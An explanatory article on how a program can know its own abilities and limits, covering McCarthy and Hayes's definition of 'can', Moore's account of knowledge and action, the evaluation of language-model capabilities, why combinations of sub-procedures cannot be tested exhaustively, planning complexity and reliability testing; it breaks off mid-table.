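# How a computer program can learn its own abilities and limits, and why it cannot test them all

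## What does it mean for a program to know what it can do?

A program's knowledge of its own abilities is the information it holds about which results it could and could not bring about. The subject belongs partly to the theory of agents, which deals with systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals, and partly to the theory of computation, which deals with what programs can and cannot do. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up in the 1960s because they wanted programs that would decide what to do by first working out what they could do. A program without this knowledge starts tasks it cannot finish and passes over others it could have managed. The knowledge is hard to get because a program with many parts can combine them in more ways than it could ever try. It therefore has to rely on a limited number of tests, learned models of its own parts, or mathematical proof.

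A small delivery robot in an office building runs on a program, which is a set of instructions for a computer. Most of those instructions are grouped into sub-procedures, named parts that each do one job and that the program can combine with others. One sub-procedure drives the robot along a corridor, another opens doors, and another works out the shortest route. Sub-procedures that act on the surroundings, such as the one that opens doors, are called skills. The robot's state is everything about it and the building that affects what happens next, including its battery charge, the contents of its memory and a chair left against the door of room 12. An office worker who asks for a parcel and notes only whether it arrives is treating the robot as a black box, judging it only by its inputs and outputs, while an engineer who reads the code for opening doors is looking inside the box.

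An ability is a result that the robot can bring about from its present state, and a limit is a result that no course of action available to it would bring about. Both definitions depend on the meaning of "can", and the worker and the engineer may well disagree about what the robot can do while both are right.

### An exact definition of "can"

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) gave the word "can" an exact meaning. They treated the world as a system of connected finite automata. A finite automaton is a device that changes state at every tick of a clock, and its new state depends only on its present state and the signals reaching it. Because chance plays no role, the starting state of the system determines everything each part will do, which makes it hard to see how a part could be *able* to do anything else.

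McCarthy and Hayes's solution was to imagine cutting every signal line that comes out of a part p and feeding signals of one's own choosing into the cut ends. Then can(p, π, s), which reads "p can bring about the condition π in the situation s", is true if some sequence of those signals would eventually put the system into a state where π holds, regardless of what p would actually have sent. They argued that this is roughly the right notion for a program that chooses by reasoning. Such a program has not yet computed what it will do, so it may reasonably treat every result that some sequence of its outputs would achieve as still possible.

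Their worked example has three parts, with numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ for their states. McCarthy (2000), returning to the example three decades later, specified that the states and signals are natural numbers, that is 0, 1, 2 and so on. Part 1 sends a signal s₁ to part 2, and part 3 sends part 2 a signal s₃. A further signal, s₂, reaches part 1 and always equals 1. The rules are:

- a₁(t+1) = a₁(t) + s₂(t)
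- a₂(t+1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t)
- a₃(t+1) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, otherwise a₃(t) + 1
- s₁(t) = 2 if a₁(t) = 0, otherwise 1
- s₂(t) = 1
- s₃(t) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, otherwise 1

All three parts start at 0. With the wiring intact, part 2 will never be in state 1. At time 0, part 1 sends 2 and part 3 sends 0, so part 2 moves to 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. After that, part 1 sends 1 at every tick, and part 2 climbs to 3, 4, 5.

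If we cut part 1's output line and send a 1 at time 0 instead of part 1's 2, part 2 moves to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. So part 1 can put part 2 in state 1, although it never will. If we cut part 3's line instead, part 1 still sends its 2, and part 2 moves to 0 + 2 + 2x, where x is whatever number we send on the cut line. This is at least 2, and part 2's state can't decrease afterward because the rule never adds a negative number, so part 3 cannot put part 2 in state 1.

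| State of part 2 at time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring intact | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Part 1's line cut, 1 fed in at every tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Part 3's line cut, 1 fed in at every tick | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

A part's limits depend on which signals it can send, which is why McCarthy's remark about natural numbers matters. If the cut line could carry −1, part 3 could hold part 2 at 0 for one tick (0 + 2 − 2 = 0) and then send 0, and part 1's next signal would lift part 2 to exactly 1.

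McCarthy and Hayes left open what "can" means when the system also receives signals from outside. On a strict reading, p can achieve the goal only if one fixed sequence of outputs works whatever signals arrive. On a looser reading, the outputs may depend on the inputs, so p can achieve the goal if some automaton in its place, reacting to what it received, would always achieve it. For example, suppose a door lock shows a new four-digit code on a screen every morning. No fixed sequence of key presses opens it every day, but a device that reads the screen and copies the digits does.

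### Where the cut falls

On either reading, what a part can do depends on its place in the system, not on what is inside it. McCarthy and Hayes admitted that this is an odd account of people. They softened it by treating a person as a chain of several parts, so that the boundary between the part and the rest of the system can fall at different points in the chain.

What a person can do depends on where we draw the line between the part that decides and everything it acts on. If the line is at the joints, a person can jump over a building or run at top speed for an hour, because some sequence of joint movements would do it. If the line is where nerve signals pass to the muscles, nobody can jump over a building, because muscles are too weak. But everybody can ride a unicycle, including people who have never sat on one, since the right nerve signals would keep them upright. McCarthy and Hayes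 also imagined a line further in, between an "organ of will" that makes decisions and the rest of the brain, which holds the knowledge of particular facts. In that case, someone who does not know the President's secret telephone number cannot dial it, even though the same person could dial those digits on request.

They did not choose one notion of "can" over the others. If the cut keeps moving inward, the series ends in a notion on which people can do only what they actually do. That notion is superfluous, but the ones before it are all useful.

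If we draw the cut at the outermost point, a program's output, the program counts as able to do a great many things. Suppose it outputs only text. Every provable theorem has a proof that can be written as text, and the password to any account is also text, so the program counts as able to produce both. If we instead draw the cut where the program picks its next sub-procedure, it counts as able to do only what those sub-procedures can do together.

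### Three claims about a safe

Suppose the delivery robot is in front of a safe whose combination is three numbers, each from 0 to 99, so there are a million possible combinations. Saying that the robot can open the safe could mean three things. It might mean that some sequence of dial turns would open the safe, which is true of any robot that can grip and turn a dial. It might mean that the robot's program would find that sequence if someone gave it the task. Or it might mean that the program knows, before the robot touches the dial, that it would find the sequence.

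McCarthy and Hayes drew up a similar list of senses in which a program can achieve a goal. In the weakest sense, a sub-program that would achieve the goal exists and would fit into memory, whether or not the program has any information about it. In a stronger sense, the program's standard problem-solving procedure will find the sub-program if the goal ever becomes one of its subgoals. In another sense, the sub-program's success follows from information in memory by a proof that the program can check. This sense suits a program that acts only on what it can prove.

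A person or program can easily have one of these without another. McCarthy noted that he might know he could give checkmate in three moves because he had read it in the newspaper's chess column, without having worked out how. Chess programs are in nearly the opposite position. They can bring about a great many results on the board but have very limited knowledge of those results as a set.

In *Reasoning about Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1980) proposed that an agent can open the safe only if it knows what action to take. He was responding to McCarthy and Hayes, who had suggested that anyone can feasibly dial his own *idea* of the combination, and that the safe will open if the idea is correct. Moore thought this notion of feasibility too weak. If the combination is 11L-22R-33L, then anyone who understands dials can feasibly dial 11L-22R-33L, and it seems to follow that anyone at all can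 open the safe. But an agent may know that the action described by "dial the combination of the safe" would work without knowing which action that is. The agent needs a description it can execute directly, much as a computer executes a program.

A course sheet from the University at Buffalo (2003) lists the axioms of a 1977 paper by Moore, among them his definition of ability:

Can(a, α) ≡ ∃c Know(a, Res(Do(a, c), α))

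In words, there is a command c such that the agent a knows that carrying out c would result in α. Because "there is a command" stands outside "knows", the agent must know of a particular command that it would work. Moore counted an agent as knowing something when it is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information. For a robot with no information about the combination, there are a million such worlds, one for each combination. Some combination opens the safe in every world, so the robot knows that *some* combination would work. But no single combination works in all million, so there is none that the robot knows will open the safe. If the robot reads the combination on a slip of paper, only one world remains, and it knows which combination to dial. However, Moore's commands also include sequences of simpler commands, and "dial all million combinations in turn" opens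 the safe in every world. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that even a robot with no information can open the safe, provided that nothing stops it from going through the whole list.

A robot may be able to open a safe before it knows the combination. Moore (1980) required only that an agent know what to do first, and know that at each later step it will know what to do next. A robot that can reach the slip of paper with the combination on it meets this requirement, because it can read the combination and then dial it. If a plan branches, the agent must know which branch to take when it gets there. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) noted that a robot will often first have to conclude that its memory does not settle a question, and then look for the answer elsewhere.

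Moore's definition covers the information a program needs but not the search it must carry out. He counts every logical consequence of what an agent knows as part of its knowledge, so a player who knows the rules of chess would know every forced win in every position, which no actual player does. Moore also did not think that skills such as riding a bicycle or playing the piano consist in having the right facts, and he put them among the physical preconditions of an action. Time matters too, because a robot with no information, taking ten seconds a try, would need about 116 days to work through the million combinations, and whether it "would find" the right one depends on how long its owner will wait.

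### What trying can mean for a machine

"Would succeed if someone set it the task" is related to an old idea in philosophy. In the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), an agent has the ability to do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. Two cases are problems for this definition. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses surely had the ability to make it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but is incapable of choosing to, so it is wrong to call him able.

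Harding and Sharadin applied the idea to machine learning in 2024. As *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) words their account, a system has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at doing X if it "tried". The word "reliably" allows for the golfer's occasional miss, since one failure among many successes doesn't rule out the ability. *Just aware enough* (2026) identifies two further features of the account. The first is the distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this distinction with a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she has misunderstood the wording of the question. The second is that success must not be a coincidence, as it would be for a system that had memorised the answers to the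 test.

The word "tried" still needs a definition. In the kind of program McCarthy and Hayes had in mind, an observer can easily tell when the program is trying to open the safe, because opening it is among the current subgoals and the problem-solving procedure is working on it. A language model, which produces text piece by piece from patterns in its training data, has no list of goals for an observer to read. Harding and Sharadin use a minimal definition, under which a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. An evaluator can check that explanation by changing the input. Suppose a model gives 42 as the sum of 17 and 25. If it was adding, replacing 17 with 18 should change the answer, but rewording the question should not. A model instructed to print 42 whatever the question fails this check. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes may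 still pass, because trying does not require success.

The check cannot distinguish two procedures that give the same output for every input. It is also less useful in a task such as translation, where nearly any change to the input should change the output, so the evaluator has few harmless changes to try. A version of Lehrer's case arises if training has left a model with the knowledge to do something but no tendency to attempt it under any input. "It would succeed if it tried" may still be true of that model, although nothing can get it to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a 2017 repair by Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires a practically available action such that, if the agent tried *that*, it would do the thing in question. They do not explain "practically available" without relying on the idea of ability, so the repair is incomplete as a general theory. It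 works better for a program with a fixed stock of sub-procedures, because the code lists the commands the program can issue.

### Answering without performing the experiment

We still need to explain what it means to say that the program *knows* it would succeed. *Matter, Mind and Models*, a 1965 paper by the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky, proposes a criterion that fits this case well. A creature that can answer a question about a hypothetical experiment without performing it has shown some knowledge of the world. Its answer must come from something inside it that stands in for the world, which Minsky called a model. By his definition, an object A* is a model of A for an observer B to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest B.

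A program knows its abilities to the extent that its predictions about which tasks it can do match what happens when it is given those tasks. For example, a robot has some of this knowledge if it can correctly report from its charging station that it can enter room 12 but not room 14, because its arm can only push and the door of room 14 has to be pulled. A robot that has to drive to each door and push it to find out lacks this knowledge until it gets there. The knowledge comes in degrees and covers some questions better than others, so the same robot may predict accurately which doors it can open but poorly which safes it can open.

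Minsky saw no paradox in a machine that contains a complete model of itself. The machine can use the model to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation, though it cannot analyse each of its steps as it takes them, because it would never get past the first. McCarthy and Hayes likewise expected that a program could inspect its whole memory and simulate, slowly, what it would do from given starting data. Simulation is useful for physical tasks, because a program can simulate a drive down the corridor without draining the battery or breaking anything. It helps much less when the task is itself a computation. A program that simulates its own search for a proof is carrying out the search, so to know the result in Minsky's sense, it would need a shorter way to find it.

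### Yes and no need different evidence

In the 1969 definition, saying that a robot can achieve a goal means that some sequence of its outputs leads to that goal. If the robot opens the safe once, that proves it could do so, at least from the state in which it started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a trained tennis player standing at the service line, ball and racquet in hand, with an equally good one who is miles from any court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability to serve there and then. Similarly, a robot that opened the safe yesterday may be unable to open it today because its battery is flat.

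To say that a program lacks an ability is to say that every possible sequence of outputs fails. After 999,999 wrong combinations, nobody has shown that the robot can't open the safe, because the last combination may work. Trials would not have established the limit of part 3 of the three-part system, because infinitely many sequences of signals could arrive on its cut line. A short argument about sums established the limit for all of those sequences together.

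A single success proves less about capabilities in Harding and Sharadin's sense. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so only in the sense that agents are able to do whatever they in fact do, without any control over the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* cautions against concluding from one test that a system has or lacks a capacity. Still, denying a capability takes more evidence than crediting one. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to credit a system with a capability, provided luck and memorised answers are ruled out. To deny the capability, an evaluator has to rule out success under every wording of the task and every allowance of time that might have let the system succeed.

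## Why can a program not simply test every combination of its sub-procedures?

Running every possible case and checking each outcome would reveal all of a program's abilities and limits. This exhaustive testing is feasible for a single safe with a million combinations. But most of what a program can do requires running several sub-procedures in sequence, and the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of sub-procedures.

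### Counting the chains

Suppose a program has n sub-procedures and runs them in chains of k steps. It has n choices at every step, so there are n^k possible chains. Three sub-procedures give 9 chains of two steps and 27 chains of three. Fifty sub-procedures give 50^10, or about 9.8 × 10^16, chains of ten steps. A program that tested a million of these every second would need about 3,100 years to test them all.

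Each extra step multiplies the work by 50, so testing chains of twelve steps would take 2,500 times as long, or nearly eight million years. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times faster could test all the chains of eleven steps in the same 3,100 years, but not all the chains of twelve.

Minsky had already made this argument about board games in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* in 1960. He estimated that searching every path would involve about 10^40 move choices in checkers and about 10^120 in chess. Even if all the particles in the galaxy worked together as one computer, he wrote, the chess search would take impossibly long. Programs now play chess far better than any person without completing that search.

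This count leaves out the inputs that most sub-procedures take, such as the destination for a drive down the corridor. If each of the fifty sub-procedures accepted ten different inputs, there would be 500 choices at every step and ten billion times as many chains of ten.

Even a single component can have too many possible inputs to test them all. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, described a machine at his university with circuitry for multiplying two 27-bit numbers (whole numbers written with 27 binary digits). Each number has 2^27 possible values, so there are 2^54 pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^16. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months. However, present-day processors also multiply 64-bit numbers, and trying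 all 2^128 pairs at the same speed would take around 10^22 years.

Dijkstra pointed out that the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime. Its users still need all of them to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. Engineers who treat the multiplier as a black box can test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that the only hope of showing convincingly that the multiplier was correct was to examine its structure.

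### Many chains lead to the same state

There is less to test than the number of chains suggests, because different chains often end in the same state. Suppose a building has twenty doors and the robot can operate each one by remote control, opening it if it is shut and shutting it if it is open. There are about ten trillion chains of ten commands. But the order of the commands doesn't affect the result, and operating a door twice undoes the change. The doors have only about a million (2^20) possible arrangements.

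A program can use this by recording the states it has reached. It runs every sub-procedure from its starting state and lists each new state it reaches. It then does the same from each state on the list, and stops when no new states appear. No sub-procedure runs more than once from any state, so the twenty doors need at most 21 million runs. At a million runs a second, that takes 21 seconds, compared with 118 days for all the chains of ten.

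The result also covers chains of every length. Helmert and Röger (2025) note in *Computational Complexity of Planning* that a plan never has to visit the same state twice, because cutting out the loop leaves a shorter plan that still reaches the goal. If there are S states, any reachable goal is therefore at most S − 1 steps away.

The difficulty is the size of S. If m yes-or-no facts describe the state, there are 2^m states, so each additional fact doubles the number. For a program with fifty sub-procedures, the cap on runs is lower than the number of ten-step chains only when m is 50 or less. With 60 facts, the cap is about 5.8 × 10^19 runs, which would take about 1.8 million years. The program's memory is also part of its state, and one kilobyte can hold 2^8192 different contents, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

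The method also assumes that the program can recognise a state and go back to it. If a hinge has worn down and the robot has no record of this, two different states look the same to it. A simulation can go back by restoring a saved copy, but a robot can't do this after dropping a parcel down a stairwell.

### How hard the question is in general

A cleverer method might decide whether a goal is reachable without checking every chain or every state. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studied this possibility for a very simple planning language, in which a state is a list of facts that are either true or false. Each sub-procedure has preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, which hold after it runs. For example, entering room 12 might have the preconditions "the robot is in the corridor" and "door 12 is open", and the postconditions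 "the robot is in room 12" and "the robot is not in the corridor".

Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The time needed may grow much faster. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for planning would yield a fast method for all of them. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists, though Bylander noted that nobody had proved this.

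Planning needs little memory because a program can repeatedly split the search in half. To check whether it can get from state A to state B in at most 1,024 steps, it tries every possible midpoint C, checking whether it can get from A to C in at most 512 steps and from C to B in at most another 512. It splits each of those checks in the same way, and after ten halvings it is checking only single steps. It has to store only about one midpoint per halving at a time, but it repeats the same work an enormous number of times.

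To prove that planning is hard, Helmert and Röger show how to turn any computation that uses a limited amount of memory into a planning task. Facts record the contents of each memory cell, and each rule of the computing machine becomes a set of sub-procedures. The goal is reachable exactly when the computation ends in "yes". A program that could always quickly tell whether a plan exists could therefore quickly predict the answer to any such computation.

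The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every sub-procedure has at most two preconditions and two postconditions, like the one for entering room 12. The exact difficulty with only one of each was still unknown when Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹*. Some restrictions make planning easy. A fast method exists if each sub-procedure changes only one fact and its preconditions only require facts to be true, never false. This case includes a slightly modified version of a standard block-stacking puzzle, because a program can always unstack everything and then build the required stacks from the table up.

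Bylander's result is about the worst case. A method could still work quickly on most of the problems a program meets, but the result gives no reason to expect one that works quickly on all of them.

### When the number of states has no limit

Some planning languages allow infinitely many states, and then there may be no program that can always determine whether a plan exists. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, showed that this problem is undecidable if the language can keep constructing names for new objects. A systematic search will eventually find a plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none. The problem is decidable if the number of objects is finite and the language cannot name new ones.

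Numbers can also make planning undecidable. *Planning over Integers* (Gnad, Helmert and colleagues, 2023) proves this for tasks with only two number variables and one variable with a finite list of values. The actions in these tasks only add fixed amounts to the numbers, and each numerical condition compares one number with a constant. The paper uses a puzzle by the mathematician Lothar Collatz as an example: halve a number if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1. The paper translates this puzzle, and all others of its type, into planning tasks whose goal is to reach 1. John Conway had shown in 1987 that for at least one puzzle of this type, no program can decide for every starting number whether it leads to 1.

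*Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) gives a method that always produces an answer for planning problems with two number variables and nothing else. Problems with three were already known to be undecidable, meaning that no such method exists for them.

Sub-procedures that call other sub-procedures raise a similar problem. In *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) showed that planning is undecidable in general when tasks break down into further tasks. According to *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems* (Tang and Bercher, 2026), the main cause is that the steps of different tasks can interleave. The problem becomes decidable, though still PSPACE-complete, if the initial list of tasks and every breakdown each contain at most one task that needs breaking down further, and that task always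 comes last. Tang and Bercher found two ways of loosening this rule that each leave the problem decidable but together make it undecidable.

A real computer has finite memory, so its numbers have a largest value and the question is decidable in principle. In practice, there are too many states to check, since two 64-bit counters alone have 2^128 joint states.

### A table with an answer for every situation

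In the 1980s, some researchers proposed that a robot's designers work out the right action for every situation in advance and store the results in a table, which they called a universal plan. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that the table would be too large. If a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, there are 2^n situations, so thirty sensors give about a billion rows.

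A compact electronic circuit might do the same job as the table, so Ginsberg counted circuits too. If a robot with n sensors only has to decide whether to act, each row of the table holds a yes or a no, and there are 2^(2^n) possible tables. There are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1) circuits with g gates, where each gate has two inputs and one output. Small circuits are far fewer than tables, so most tables need a large circuit. Ginsberg estimated its size at about 2^n gates. Solving his inequality gives a somewhat lower figure, about 20 million gates for thirty sensors, but the number still nearly doubles with each new sensor.

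This argument applies to a typical table, but useful tables may not be typical. Minsky had discussed a similar count for switching circuits in 1960. He observed that engineers who build interesting large machines usually don't run into the problem the count implies, presumably because they build them out of functions that have already proved useful. Ginsberg accepted that a particular table might be compact, especially if the sensors did most of the processing. He also had no objection to planning ahead for all the reasonably likely situations, but he thought it impractical to prepare an answer for every possible situation.

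### A program the size of a mind

Cherniak's *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) makes a related argument about checking a program rather than storing its answers. It roughly estimates that a program reproducing a whole human mind would have three million elements, two million of them memories of personal experiences. At a million tests a second, trying every ordered pair of elements would take about 104 days, and every ordered triple more than 850,000 years.

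Engineers can test even a very large computer memory by sampling its cells, because the cells are relatively independent. Cherniak thought a mind's program would be different because almost any belief can bear on any other, so a fault in one place spreads. His example was checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent. The most direct way is a truth table, which has one line for every combination of true and false beliefs. For 138 independent beliefs, a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would still not have finished if it had started at the big bang.

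A truth table is the crudest way to check consistency, though. Modern programs can often check thousands of statements by exploiting their structure. Cherniak's example is therefore evidence against exhaustive checking, but not against every kind of checking. He concluded that a correct program for the mind might exist even if no one could show that it was correct.

### Combining the skills of a language model

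In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) applied the counting argument to language models. By a "skill" they meant a way of using language, such as metaphor, not an action on the surroundings. In their test, a model must write a short text on a chosen topic that shows k skills picked at random from a list of N. One task was to write at most two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; hence Q".

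The order of the skills doesn't matter here, so there are fewer sets than chains, but a list of 1,000 skills still has more than 10^10 sets of four and more than 10^12 sets of five. Yu and colleagues used 101 skills and 100 topics, which give about 7.9 billion combinations of five skills and a topic. They saw this as an advantage, because developers could not train a model on every possible question and most of the combinations would be missing from its training text. They estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills involved a combination it had never seen. But the large number of combinations also means that no set of test questions can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A few hundred random questions are enough to estimate a model's average score, but not to find out which combinations fail.

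Libraries of skills for AI agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. The test material in *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (2026) includes 65 real tasks and a library of 196 skills, which can form 19,110 pairs. If each task used a different pair, the tasks would cover about 0.34% of the pairs.

Testers could skip most combinations if skills that work separately always worked together. Some evidence points that way. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a small language model learned two Skill-Mix skills separately, each as a new "word" added to its vocabulary. The model could then use both skills in one text with high accuracy, although it had never trained on them together.

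*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found much less reliable results with simple operations on strings of digits and edits to records. For example, one skill moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that into 66747328. When the models had to apply two separately learned skills in one go, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When they wrote down the result of the first skill before applying the second, it was between 88.2% and 100%. In a repeat of the *Skill Neologisms* set-up, accuracy also depended on the order of the skills, at about 13% in one order and between 44% and 90% in the other. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the figures may not carry over to large agents, but they show that a model can learn two skills separately and still fail to combine them.

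### Adding one more sub-procedure

A fifty-first sub-procedure adds about 2.1 × 10^16 new chains of ten, which would take another 680 years to test. It can also invalidate earlier results, especially failures. Suppose the robot has tried everything and failed to enter room 14, because the door has to be pulled. That result holds only until someone gives the robot a sub-procedure for pulling.

If the new sub-procedure leaves the others and their surroundings unchanged, the robot can still achieve everything it could before by running the same chains. But it may no longer find the right chain, because it has one more option to choose from and may choose badly.

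Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, measured this effect in AI agents doing office tasks with and without libraries of written skills. Across eighteen comparisons, adding a library turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. They examined 81 of the new failures and attributed 14 to skills that the agent had never invoked. The model read the descriptions of those skills at every step, which seems to have been enough to change its behaviour.

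Replacing a sub-procedure can do as much damage as adding one. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, two models learned skills alongside particular partner skills and reached median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3% on the combinations. Median accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when the researchers replaced the partners with separately trained versions of the same operations, each at least 90% accurate on its own. Black-box tests of each replacement would not have revealed the problem. In a program with fifty sub-procedures, replacing one puts in doubt every chain that contains it. That is 18% of the chains of ten, which would take about 570 years to test.

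## What can a limited number of tests establish?

A program that can run only a tiny fraction of its possible chains can still learn roughly how often it fails, if its tests resemble the situations it will meet. The tests can't show that it will never fail, because a run of successes doesn't rule out a rare failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose the delivery robot opens doors 3,000 times in a row without failing. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

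- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a robot that passes 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. This means that if its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, it would pass all 3,000 tests at most 5% of the time. Thirty passes without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 10.

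The rule gives an upper limit on a rate, not an estimate of it. Drug safety researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make these side effects look more common than they are. A trial with 300 patients can't bring the limit below 1 in 100, even if the true rate is one in a million.

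The chances multiply only if the trials are independent. If the robot opened the same door 3,000 times in one morning, it learned a lot about that door but little about the others. If a sub-procedure always gives the same output for the same input, repeating a test provides no new information.

The rule also assumes that each kind of case comes up as often in testing as in real use. If the robot did all its tests by day but cleaners leave trolleys against the doors at night, the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 applies only to daytime. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. At the time, nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

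### How small failure rates add up

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be fine for a single door, but not for a long chain of steps. Dijkstra gave a simple formula for large programs: if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about

P = p^N

The same multiplication applies to a chain of steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a chain of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, one of a hundred steps about 90%, and one of a thousand about 37%.

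For a thousand-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 passes in a row to show that a sub-procedure is this reliable. The program could instead run the whole chain 300 times, which is also 300,000 steps. That would catch faults that arise only when the steps are combined, but the result would apply only to that one chain.

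The formula treats the failures of different steps as unrelated. If most of them come from a shared cause, such as a flat battery, they will cluster in a few bad runs, and more chains will succeed than the formula predicts. The success rate will also be higher than predicted if the program notices a failed step and repeats it, and lower if one step tends to leave the robot in an awkward position for the next.

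### When failures must be extremely rare

Some programs need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. A commonly quoted requirement for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even this rate would leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. That is about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

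Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't save enough time. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority answer. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were unrelated, two versions would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would be if failures were unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others, so an input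 that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Testers would therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which again takes an impractical amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion for an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for t hours without failing. They calculated that the chance of it running for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so there is an even chance that it will last as long again. To expect a billion more hours at even odds, the observer must already have seen a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Anyone who claims that much confidence after a short test is relying mostly on what they believed before it. Faults that rarely cause errors are also common. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of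 running.

Testing can still establish very low failure rates for programs that seldom have to act and that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Faster computers have since made long simulated tests more practical. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini warned that doubts about whether the simulation and the means of checking the answers are correct then limit what such tests can show. They also denied having set one numerical limit for all systems. How much a tester can show depends on the system and on the evidence available, which may include the system's internal structure as well as its outputs.

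### Testing every pair of settings

A covering array is a list of tests designed to catch faults that appear only when particular settings coincide. It includes every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, without including every full combination. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give an example with three on/off switches:

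| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | off | off |
| B | on | on | off |
| C | on | off | on |
| D | off | on | on |

Suppose we test three on/off switches first with all of them off, then with each pair on and the third off. These four tests cover every combination of settings for any two switches: both off, both on, and each one on while the other is off. Covering every combination of all three switches would take eight tests. The four tests would miss a fault that appears only when all three switches are on.

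The savings increase with the number of settings. A word processor with ten on/off options for formatting text has 1,024 possible combinations of settings. There are 120 ways to choose three of the options, and each group of three can be set in eight ways, which makes 960 cases. Each test covers 120 of these cases, so at least eight tests are necessary. Kuhn and colleagues show an array of only 13 tests that covers all 960.

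This method works well if most faults involve few settings. NIST researchers and others examined recorded failures in several kinds of software and counted how many settings or inputs had to coincide to trigger each one. The table gives the cumulative percentages that Kuhn and colleagues report:

| Settings or inputs involved | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
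|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
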